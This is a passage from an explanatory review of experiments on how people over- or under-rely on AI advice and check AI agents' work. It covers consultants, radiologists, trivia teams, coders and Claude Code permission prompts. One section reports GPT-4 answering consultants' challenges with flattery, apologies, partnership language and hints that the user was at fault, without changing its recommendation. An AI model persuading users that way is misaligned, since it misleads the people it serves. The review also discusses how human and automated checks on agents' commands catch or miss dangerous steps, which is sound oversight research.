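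The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the planted wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those unopened puzzles, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it. So of every 100 people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, about 80 gave its answer, but only about 27 of those 80 would otherwise have been right.

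### Confidence and the missing "I don't know"

Participants with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those working alone (77.0 against 65.3 out of 100), even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who received wrong answers on more of their puzzles were not detectably less confident. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found it about equally high after right and wrong advice. Confidence still gave some indication of accuracy, since a ten-point rise went with 22 per cent higher odds of being right.

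Extra confidence can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online texts seldom describe, and their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly.

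In the opening experiment, participants declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 6 per cent when they could ask the model. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Another version showed the advice automatically, the way a search engine shows an AI summary. With no money at stake, participants in that version declined 35 per cent of the questions without advice and 1 per cent with it, so the drop occurred even when they had not asked for advice.

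The extra answers were mostly wrong. When nothing was at stake, participants without AI got 27.5 per cent of all questions right, and those with it got 9.2 per cent. Because participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of not knowing. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

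In professional work, saying "I don't know" is often useful because it prompts someone to find the answer. If the London analyst tells her colleagues that she can't establish the Polish growth rate, somebody will probably call Warsaw, but nobody will if she confidently gives them a wrong figure.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail, and they never found out which answers were wrong. Someone who believes from everyday experience that a chatbot gets 80% of simple factual questions right can reasonably give its answer. The experiments show that people failed to notice when questions were beyond the model's ability, but not that "I don't know" answers would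 drop as much with a model that was usually right. The researchers say this is still untested.

### Money, feedback and time pressure

If people follow wrong advice partly to save effort, they should follow it less when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by paying some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducting 10 cents for each wrong one, and leaving the total unchanged for "I don't know". In the experiment where these participants saw a reminder of the terms at every question, they consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for participants without the incentive. They also answered 16 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 11 per cent, and declined to answer 8 per cent, compared with 2 per cent. Among people without AI, the money made no real difference to accuracy.

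Participants with AI still did poorly. They got 16 per cent of questions right, declined 8 per cent and got 76 per cent wrong, losing an average of 6 cents a question. Participants without AI got 27 per cent right, declined 41 per cent and lost about half a cent a question, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

In an experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them straight away whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice (92.2 per cent, compared with 87.6), so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but the film questions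 came without feedback, which suggests that money has some effect by itself.

Even with payment and feedback, participants still accepted most of the wrong advice. Every participant did one puzzle without the chatbot. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, but raised accuracy on puzzles with faulty advice only from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. The gap between working alone and working with a faulty chatbot therefore grew from about 12 points to about 19. Participants rejected more bad advice when they tried harder, but they would also have solved more puzzles correctly without it.

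A time limit had much less effect on how much people relied on the chatbot. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle, which cut accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. But people under pressure did not open the chatbot more often (49.9 per cent of puzzles, against 53.9 without a limit), and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3 per cent, against 74.6). Because typing a question and reading the reply also used up some of the 30 seconds, this is only weak evidence against the idea that people follow wrong answers mainly because they are short of time.

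### When the user objects

Professionals seldom get instant feedback on whether an answer is right. If they doubt a chatbot's answer, it is easiest to question the chatbot. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo and colleagues studied what happens when they do. They followed 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment and who tried to validate its output. They logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

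Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how GPT-4's replies escalated when consultants questioned its recommendations. GPT-4 first produced more supporting statistics and information. If the consultant pressed further, the replies turned to apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Continued questioning brought a wider range of rhetoric, including displays of careful calculation, further arguments, and the use of "we" to present the exchange as a partnership. Some replies included an apology for an error but called it minor, and others suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the data.

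Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, reports that there were 244 consultants. The 72 are probably those among them who tried to check GPT-4's work, which would mean that about seven in ten never did.

This study describes what the model wrote, not what the consultants did as a result. No comparison group received neutral replies to the same challenges, so the study can't show that the rhetoric changed anybody's final recommendation. A consultant who gave in may have been persuaded by the figures, flattered or worn down, or may have wanted to finish.

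The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the GPT-4 of 2023 is out of date, and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's expert judgement. The task does seem to have a correct answer, because it closely resembles the brand task in the earlier BCG experiment, where more than four in five consultants working without AI reached the answer that the researchers counted as correct.

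The age of the model is a bigger problem for both BCG studies. A model's response to a challenge depends on how its developers trained it, so a newer one may defend its errors less, but it may also change its answers too easily. If a model changes its answer when challenged, whether it was right or wrong, the change doesn't help the user judge whether the original answer was correct.

Later work doesn't repeat the consulting task with a current model, but it extends the basic finding to other systems. The studies of Pakistani doctors and puzzle solvers used GPT-4o, and the study with film questions used a newer model. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, but all three failed the hardest question. Better models give people fewer wrong answers to follow, but this doesn't necessarily make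 people better at rejecting the wrong answers that remain.

### Why people follow

Several explanations fit these results, and most of the experiments can't distinguish between them. To isolate one, a researcher has to vary the cause it proposes while keeping the advice the same.

| Possible reason | What would isolate it | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, confident wording | The same wrong answer in confident and in hesitant wording | Used fluent advice throughout |
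| Anchoring on the first answer seen | Advice shown before or after the person's own attempt | Did not vary the order |
| Saved effort | Different rewards for accuracy, or different costs of checking | Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment; Shaw and Nave varied payment and feedback together, and time |
| Borrowed confidence | A change in confidence that does not come from the advice | Showed that access to AI raises confidence |
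| Persuasion under challenge | Neutral or insistent replies, assigned at random | Randazzo and colleagues recorded the replies |

The best-supported explanation is that people follow wrong advice to save effort. Payment changed how often people sought and followed the same advice, so some of them must have been able to scrutinize it more than they had. But a penalty for wrong answers could work by making people more cautious, without making them think harder.

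The idea that fluent wording makes wrong advice convincing rests mostly on theory. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out that language ordinarily comes from people and expresses what they believe and understand. Readers may therefore see understanding in any coherent, responsive text, much as they see faces in clouds, an effect the paper calls "linguistic pareidolia". This would explain why wrong advice was so convincing in these experiments, but not any difference in how people responded to right and wrong advice, since both came in the same fluent prose. It is also unclear whether confident wording has the same effect in every language.

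Anchoring usually means starting from a number and adjusting too little. The puzzles and film questions are poor tests of it, because people generally gave either the AI's answer or their own, with nothing in between. Estimates of a growth rate would show it better, because weight of advice measures how far people move toward the AI's estimate. Some evidence suggests that order matters. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right rate of reliance. Shaw also recommends answering first in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, though his experiments did not test this.

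The researchers gave people access to AI at random, so the access must have caused the higher confidence ratings. It is less clear that confidence makes people accept advice. They may accept an answer for some other reason, then feel confident because they have an answer and an explanation. Marcoccia and colleagues say that their data can't separate trust in the AI from two other possibilities: a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit, or its fluency may cut short the doubt that would have made someone pause.

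Some people are more likely than others to follow wrong AI advice, but the evidence on why is only suggestive. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports that BCG consultants who gave GPT-4 particular sub-tasks, such as summarising, and kept the judgement for themselves coped better than colleagues who used it passively. But the consultants chose how to use it, and those who were already good at spotting errors may have been more likely to choose this approach.

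### From planted errors to real harm

The obvious objection to all this is that the errors were far too common. The misled doctors had errors in half of their cases, the chatbot was wrong on half of the puzzles, and the film questions defeated the model almost every time. The experiments therefore measure susceptibility, meaning how likely people are to go wrong when the advice is wrong. To get from there to the rate of harm, one also has to know how often the advice is wrong, and to count what people gain when it is right. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, then

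average effect of access = (1 − e) × gain from right advice − e × loss from wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, right advice from a chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. The chatbot was wrong half of the time, but participants with access to it still did better overall than people working alone (about 51 per cent against 46). On those figures, access to the chatbot would lower average accuracy only if it were wrong on more than about 64 per cent of the puzzles. If it were wrong on 5 per cent, the net gain would be about 23 points, with wrong advice lowering average accuracy by less than one point.

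That last calculation assumes that people are no more likely to accept an error when errors are rare, which is doubtful. People who rarely find a system wrong have less reason to check it. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues with confidently held answers, an adviser with a perfect record misled about three times as many people as one that had always been wrong. Experiments in which advice is often wrong may therefore understate how likely people are to accept a rare error from a reliable system.

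At least on these puzzles, however, greater susceptibility to wrong advice could not cancel out the benefit of a tenfold drop in errors. The loss from each piece of wrong advice would also have to rise tenfold, from 14 points to 143, but it can't exceed 46 because people working alone solved only 46 per cent of the puzzles.

Real errors may also differ in kind from planted ones. Shaw and Nave planted the most tempting mistake, which was probably harder to reject than an ordinary one. The errors in the first BCG experiment and in the film questions were the models' own, although the researchers had picked the tasks to produce them. In practice, a good model's remaining errors may cluster in unusual or difficult cases, where the professional is also least able to spot them. Average accuracy also gives every answer the same weight, but one figure that misprices a company may outweigh twenty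 routine figures that an agent gets right.

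## Experiments in which people reject correct advice

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas usually forecast better than human experts, and that the experts tend not to believe it. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied when people reject such a formula even though using it would earn them more money.

In the first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how past business students had ranked in their class. They could stake their earnings on their own ten predictions or on those of a statistical model that used the same information. Before choosing, each person saw how accurate 15 of the model's predictions had been, how accurate 15 of their own had been, both, or neither.

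People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. The same thing happened in all four studies that varied what people saw, including one in which 1,036 people ranked American states by airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model. In three of the four, the drop was also clear among people who had watched the model beat the human forecaster. (In the other, it could have been chance.)

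It was reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, its predictions came within five percentiles of the truth for fewer than two students in ten, which probably disappointed people who had heard that "thoughtful analysts" built it. The mistake was to be more forgiving of the human predictions, which were less accurate. Average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its predictions and 2.6 among those who had, while confidence in the human predictions hardly changed when people saw that they were wrong. This criticism applies best to people who saw both sets of results, since those who saw only the model's errors had nothing to compare them with.

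### Preferring an algorithm and still following it too little

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave people identical advice and changed only its label. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, their average weight of advice was 0.45 if they thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when forecasting song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When asked to predict the attraction result, 119 researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

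The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg's participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model's results did not avoid it either. People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, 88 per cent of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66 per cent chose it over themselves. The type of task may matter too, since earlier studies found that people prefer their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to an algorithm's. But the attraction experiment shows that people can also accept an algorithm's advice on subjective tasks.

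People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm drew on 314 people's guesses. Participants would have done best to replace their own guess with the algorithm's, but they moved only about a third of the way towards it. They moved about a quarter of the way towards a single other person's guess, where half would have been best, so they fell further short with the algorithm.

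Logg and colleagues also compared 301 members of the public with 70 professionals who worked in American national security. Both groups estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and forecast three events: Tesla's sales of electric cars, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. The public relied more on the algorithm's advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either. The public forecast more accurately than the professionals when the advice came from the algorithm, and about as accurately when it came from people.

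The professionals discounted advice from people too, so they had no particular aversion to algorithms. The result is also hard to attribute to expertise alone, because the groups differed in other ways (67 of the 70 professionals were men, for instance), car sales were outside the professionals' field, and the advice on sanctions was poor, giving a 12 per cent chance to something that happened.

### Radiologists and a second reading

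Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers scored the radiologists' assessments against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance.

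The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, which made the estimates more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings, although both relied on the same images.

Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading alone would raise the odds to 3 to 1 in favour, and so would the AI's. If they had separate evidence, the odds would multiply to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. If both had noticed the same shadow, the AI's agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 75 per cent. A radiologist who assumes the evidence is separate, but gives the AI's reading half the weight that separate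 evidence deserves, multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 instead of by 3. She ends up at about 5.2 to 1, or 84 per cent, which is still too high if she and the AI noticed the same shadow.

In the researchers' model, double counting can make the AI's advice harmful, but giving the AI too little weight can't do so by itself, because a small move towards good evidence is still an improvement. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire in cases like the example, where giving it full weight would take the radiologist to 90 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's advice with their own judgement properly, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

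*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports a separate experiment in which people gave an AI too little weight. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from the 227 radiologists and found that, among those of similar accuracy, the AI was more helpful to those whose confidence was closer to their actual performance.

In an experiment, radiologists have to look at the AI's prediction. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) instead observed how radiologists used AI tools at work in three departments of a large American hospital. The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their decisions. They questioned each result and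 related it to their own reading, which took a lot of time when they were already overstretched.

The departments that diagnosed breast cancer and assessed bone age did not do this. Lebovitz and colleagues describe radiologists there as either regularly ignoring the AI's results or accepting them without much thought. Not having time to question a result can apparently lead to either under-reliance or over-reliance.

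Experience with a tool can also make professionals more willing to accept its output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Agreement rates alone can't show whether they had learned that the AI was reliable or had stopped checking so carefully.

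### Withholding advice

People may reject a system's advice for reasons other than seeing it fail. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied an AI adviser that made no mistakes. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed checks for attention and understanding. Each person made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or managing debt. They picked an option, read the AI's recommendation and reasoning, and could then switch. Participants never learned whether their choices were right. The researchers note that experts often get AI support in a similar form, and cite a field experiment on investment decisions by Yang, Bauer and colleagues.

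One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would give advice only when this was likely to help, and the AI then withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice | Difference |
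|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

The fall among non-experts could be chance, but the contrast between the two groups probably isn't (p = 0.016).

Withholding some advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues examined decisions in which experts had first chosen a poor option. When the AI always advised, acceptance fell from 56.7 per cent in the early decisions to 41.4 per cent in the later ones. When it withheld some advice, acceptance rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. The 25.8-point difference in the later decisions is statistically significant, but the decline under constant advice is not (p = 0.082), and the analysis covers only 182 decisions.

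The "experts" were people who rated their own financial skill highly on three questions. They were not necessarily financial professionals or good at the task. When the researchers replaced these self-ratings with people's accuracy before advice, accuracy did not predict how people responded to withheld advice, so the effect depended on how expert people felt.

Many of the refusals in the table were not mistakes. Every decision had two good options, and on the last two decisions the AI recommended the other good option to anyone who had already picked one, so those people lost nothing by refusing. Among experts who had started with a poor option, the rise in acceptance was borderline significant (p = 0.055). In an exploratory analysis, withholding advice improved the experts' final accuracy relative to everyone else's.

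The AI that always advised may also have looked less reliable than it was. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended a different good option even to people who had chosen well. People who knew their choice was good could have mistaken this for an error. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that experts who had encountered more disagreement later accepted less advice, but their study split 115 experts between two groups and could easily have missed an effect.

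### Trivia players with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams across two tournaments and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Their final answers were right 81.7 per cent of the time, more often than if they had always picked the better of the two AI answers (77.6 per cent).

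When the players were wrong and an AI teammate had the right answer, they failed to adopt it in 3.9 per cent of 998 cases. When they were right to begin with, they switched to a wrong AI answer in 1.7 per cent of 666 cases. Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was the more common problem. (The two counts add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the study, so the rates may not be exact.)

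That conclusion depends on which cases are compared. In 604 of the 666 cases where players had the right answer, at least one AI teammate agreed with them, so they had little reason to abandon it. When both teammates disagreed with them, players gave up a right answer in 12.9 per cent of 62 cases but kept a wrong one in only 2.0 per cent of 967. The rate of being misled was therefore higher in these cases, although it happened only eight times.

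The players failed to adopt a right answer in 16.9 per cent of cases where they were confident, compared with 1.1 per cent where they were unsure. They did so most often when one AI teammate shared their wrong answer and the other had the right one, keeping the wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of 31 such cases. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but agreement from an AI teammate was usually a sign that the answer was right, as it was in the 604 cases above.

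On other questions, the first player to buzz in answered for the team, and an AI teammate could do this without asking anyone. Teams could "mute" it, a decision closer to whether to let an AI agent work unsupervised. After an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, one team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. Most muted later than they should have, but when teams muted too early, they were early by almost ten questions on average. Muted teammates still gave advice on the other questions, so a team could stop an AI from answering alone without losing its advice.

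### Why people reject good advice

The best-supported explanation for why people reject correct advice is that they have seen the algorithm make mistakes, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the model's results. But this can't fully explain the other findings, since the professionals in Logg's study discounted an algorithm without seeing it fail.

Self-confidence also appears to make people less likely to rely on a model. In one of Dietvorst's studies, some people earned money for coming within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of within five. The easier target made them more confident in their own predictions but not in the model's, and they chose the model less often. But confidence doesn't fully explain people's choices. People who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster mostly bet on the human. In Logg's airline experiment, people rated their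 confidence in the algorithm at 3.7 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.9, yet a third still chose their own estimate.

The effort of reconciling two opinions is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. Self-rated experts in the finance experiment reported less mental effort when the AI withheld some advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), while other people reported no change. Wolczynski and colleagues estimate that the lower effort raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. They also measured effort after the decisions, so people who had accepted more advice may have remembered the task as easier.

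Fear of blame could strongly affect whether professionals use an algorithm's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting another person. A doctor who expects that reaction might avoid the algorithm even if she thinks it is right. But participants in these experiments didn't have to justify their choices to a patient, a client or a manager, so the experiments provide little evidence of how strong this fear is. Fear of blame could also lead a professional to follow the algorithm, if she expected more blame for overruling it.

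Professionals may also see an accurate system as a threat to their standing. Dietvorst's participants were more willing to bet on the model over another person than over themselves, and the researchers suggest that aversion may be stronger among people who are at risk of being replaced by an algorithm. Logg and colleagues confirmed the difference by randomly assigning people to one of the two choices. But the participants' careers did not depend on estimating airline traffic, and people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger, which could explain the difference without any threat to their standing.

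### Do experts under-rely and novices over-rely?

Some evidence fits this popular claim. The national security professionals took less advice than the public and did worse as a result. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), doctors who were not radiologists relied on the AI more than radiologists did, and its errors hurt their performance more. Among the trivia players, at least one strong team under-relied and at least one weak team over-relied, though nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

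The claim does not hold as a general rule, though. The members of the public in Logg's study also gave advice too little weight, and doctors and management consultants have often followed wrong advice in other experiments. Members of the same profession can also differ widely. In the embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

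Experts should also reject advice more often than novices, because they are right more often. Suppose an AI adviser answers a yes/no question about each of 100 leases and gets 80 right, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the person it advises. A novice who is right half of the time will disagree with it on 50 leases, and the AI will be right on 40 of them. An expert who is right 90% of the time will disagree with it on 26, and the AI will be right on only 8. With no other information, the novice should follow the AI whenever they disagree, while the expert should always keep their own answer. A low acceptance rate among experts is therefore evidence of under-reliance only if it also makes them less accurate, as it did for Logg's professionals.

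An expert may also know something that the AI doesn't. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. It included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. Dietvorst's participants did not have this reason to reject the model's advice, because they worked from the same facts as the model.

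People with extra information can still be wrong to reject advice. In the embolism study, radiologists sometimes diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54 per cent of the follow-up scans done within 30 days of these diagnoses, the radiologists and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, although a clot can also dissolve with treatment.

The analyst who left the lease clause out of her memo had no information about it that the system lacked. She would have had a good reason to reject the system's answer if, say, the landlord's lawyer had told her about a later amendment.

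## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

In most experiments with AI advisers, people had their own answer before they saw the AI's, or could have worked one out in a minute or two. Someone who receives finished work from an agent usually has no answer of their own to compare it with. If an agent's memo puts Polish market growth at 6 per cent, a London analyst may have no estimate of her own that would make her doubt the figure, so she has to think of what might be wrong before she can look for it.

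Finished work also tends to come with signs that it is sound. Code runs and passes its tests, a spreadsheet adds up, and a memo has footnotes. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so code that passes them can still have errors elsewhere.

### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks, such as merging class timetables or totalling members' charges, with an AI coding agent. Participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python as intermediate. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. The code had to pass a set of hidden tests before they could submit it. The instructions warned them that these tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

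Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the code they got was correct for one task. For another, it had a silent defect, so it was wrong but passed the tests. For the remaining task, it failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second round.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8 per cent) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51.4 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, while average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5.

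Participants had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect, on a five-point scale. Some of that difference may be hindsight, since fixing a bug gives people reason to feel they were thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect, so the gap does not show that five more minutes of checking would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

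More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice in delegating apparently hadn't taught people to check the agent's work, although a study of 36 people could miss a modest effect.

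Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In their study, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements about what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers were right about 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

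The analyst assumed that her check would catch 80 per cent of wrong figures, which made checking a £500 figure worth £8 on average. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39 per cent of silent defects over both rounds. If her check were no better than theirs, it would be worth about £4. For a figure that matters, improving the check would help her more than repeating it.

### Where a check goes wrong

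One task was to work out what each member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it instead of subtracting it. A member charged £40 and refunded £40 would still appear to owe £40.

Running the supplied example again doesn't necessarily reveal this bug. A sensible test with a cancelled charge gives the right answer and may leave the programmer more confident than before. The test that reveals the bug has an approved charge and an equal refund for the same member, where the total should be zero. To think of that test, the programmer has to go back to the requirements and look for one that nobody has tested, though reading the code closely enough would also reveal the bug. Even so, this was the easiest of the six, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 noticed that the timetable code merged two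 classes when one began at the moment the other ended.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did on each task with a silent defect. Their counts show how the 43 missed defects got through.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
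| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In about two-thirds of the failures, participants ran no check that targeted the task's specific requirements. Most of these participants did something beyond the required tests and felt they were evaluating the solution. One explained that they had run the test cases and the required tests, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

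A manager who judged oversight by counting clicks, questions or test runs could easily make the same mistake, and would learn little about who was checking the agent's work well. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62 per cent of their time on the task not typing, presumably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it.

Participants improved in the second round by checking better rather than more often. They went beyond the required tests in about 92 per cent of tasks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second, but the share in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent. Seeing their first-round results may have helped. One participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two effects because no group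 did the second round without feedback. Professionals rarely learn their score after three pieces of work or have reason to suspect that one in three contains a hidden defect.

### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had stopped checking. One recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". This suggests an obvious error might make people check the next piece of work more carefully.

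The experiment gives the idea weak support. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50 per cent). When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent). Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more success would have doubled the rate. The paper also reports that participants fixed 40 per cent of all 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the two groups add up to 13. The missing success could belong to the smaller group.

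The figures also don't fit well with the explanation that vigilance wears off. Participants fixed 38.9 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. If a failure made people more careful only for a while, their success rate should have dropped back to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences in task difficulty, but the six people may simply have been poorer at finding defects. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

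### Approving an agent's commands

Many agents also ask for permission as they work, so that a person can stop a harmful step before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well this protects people. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew to be a study, without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous would run if they approved it.)

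The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks commands it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through. Having a person review those 116 would therefore have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures in an article explaining why it was making auto mode the default. It therefore had reasons to choose dangerous commands that its own check recognises and to publish favourable comparisons. The article also doesn't include the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the experiment. This matters because a check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but be unusable.

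The test environment could have raised or lowered the figure for humans. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have guessed, correctly, that no command could do any damage. A developer with a live customer database would probably check more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Clearly dangerous commands are also presumably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, so ordinary users have less reason to watch for them.

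These biases probably can't explain the whole gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, but they make it unwise to assume either rate would hold in a real company.

### Habit, or prompts that nobody can read

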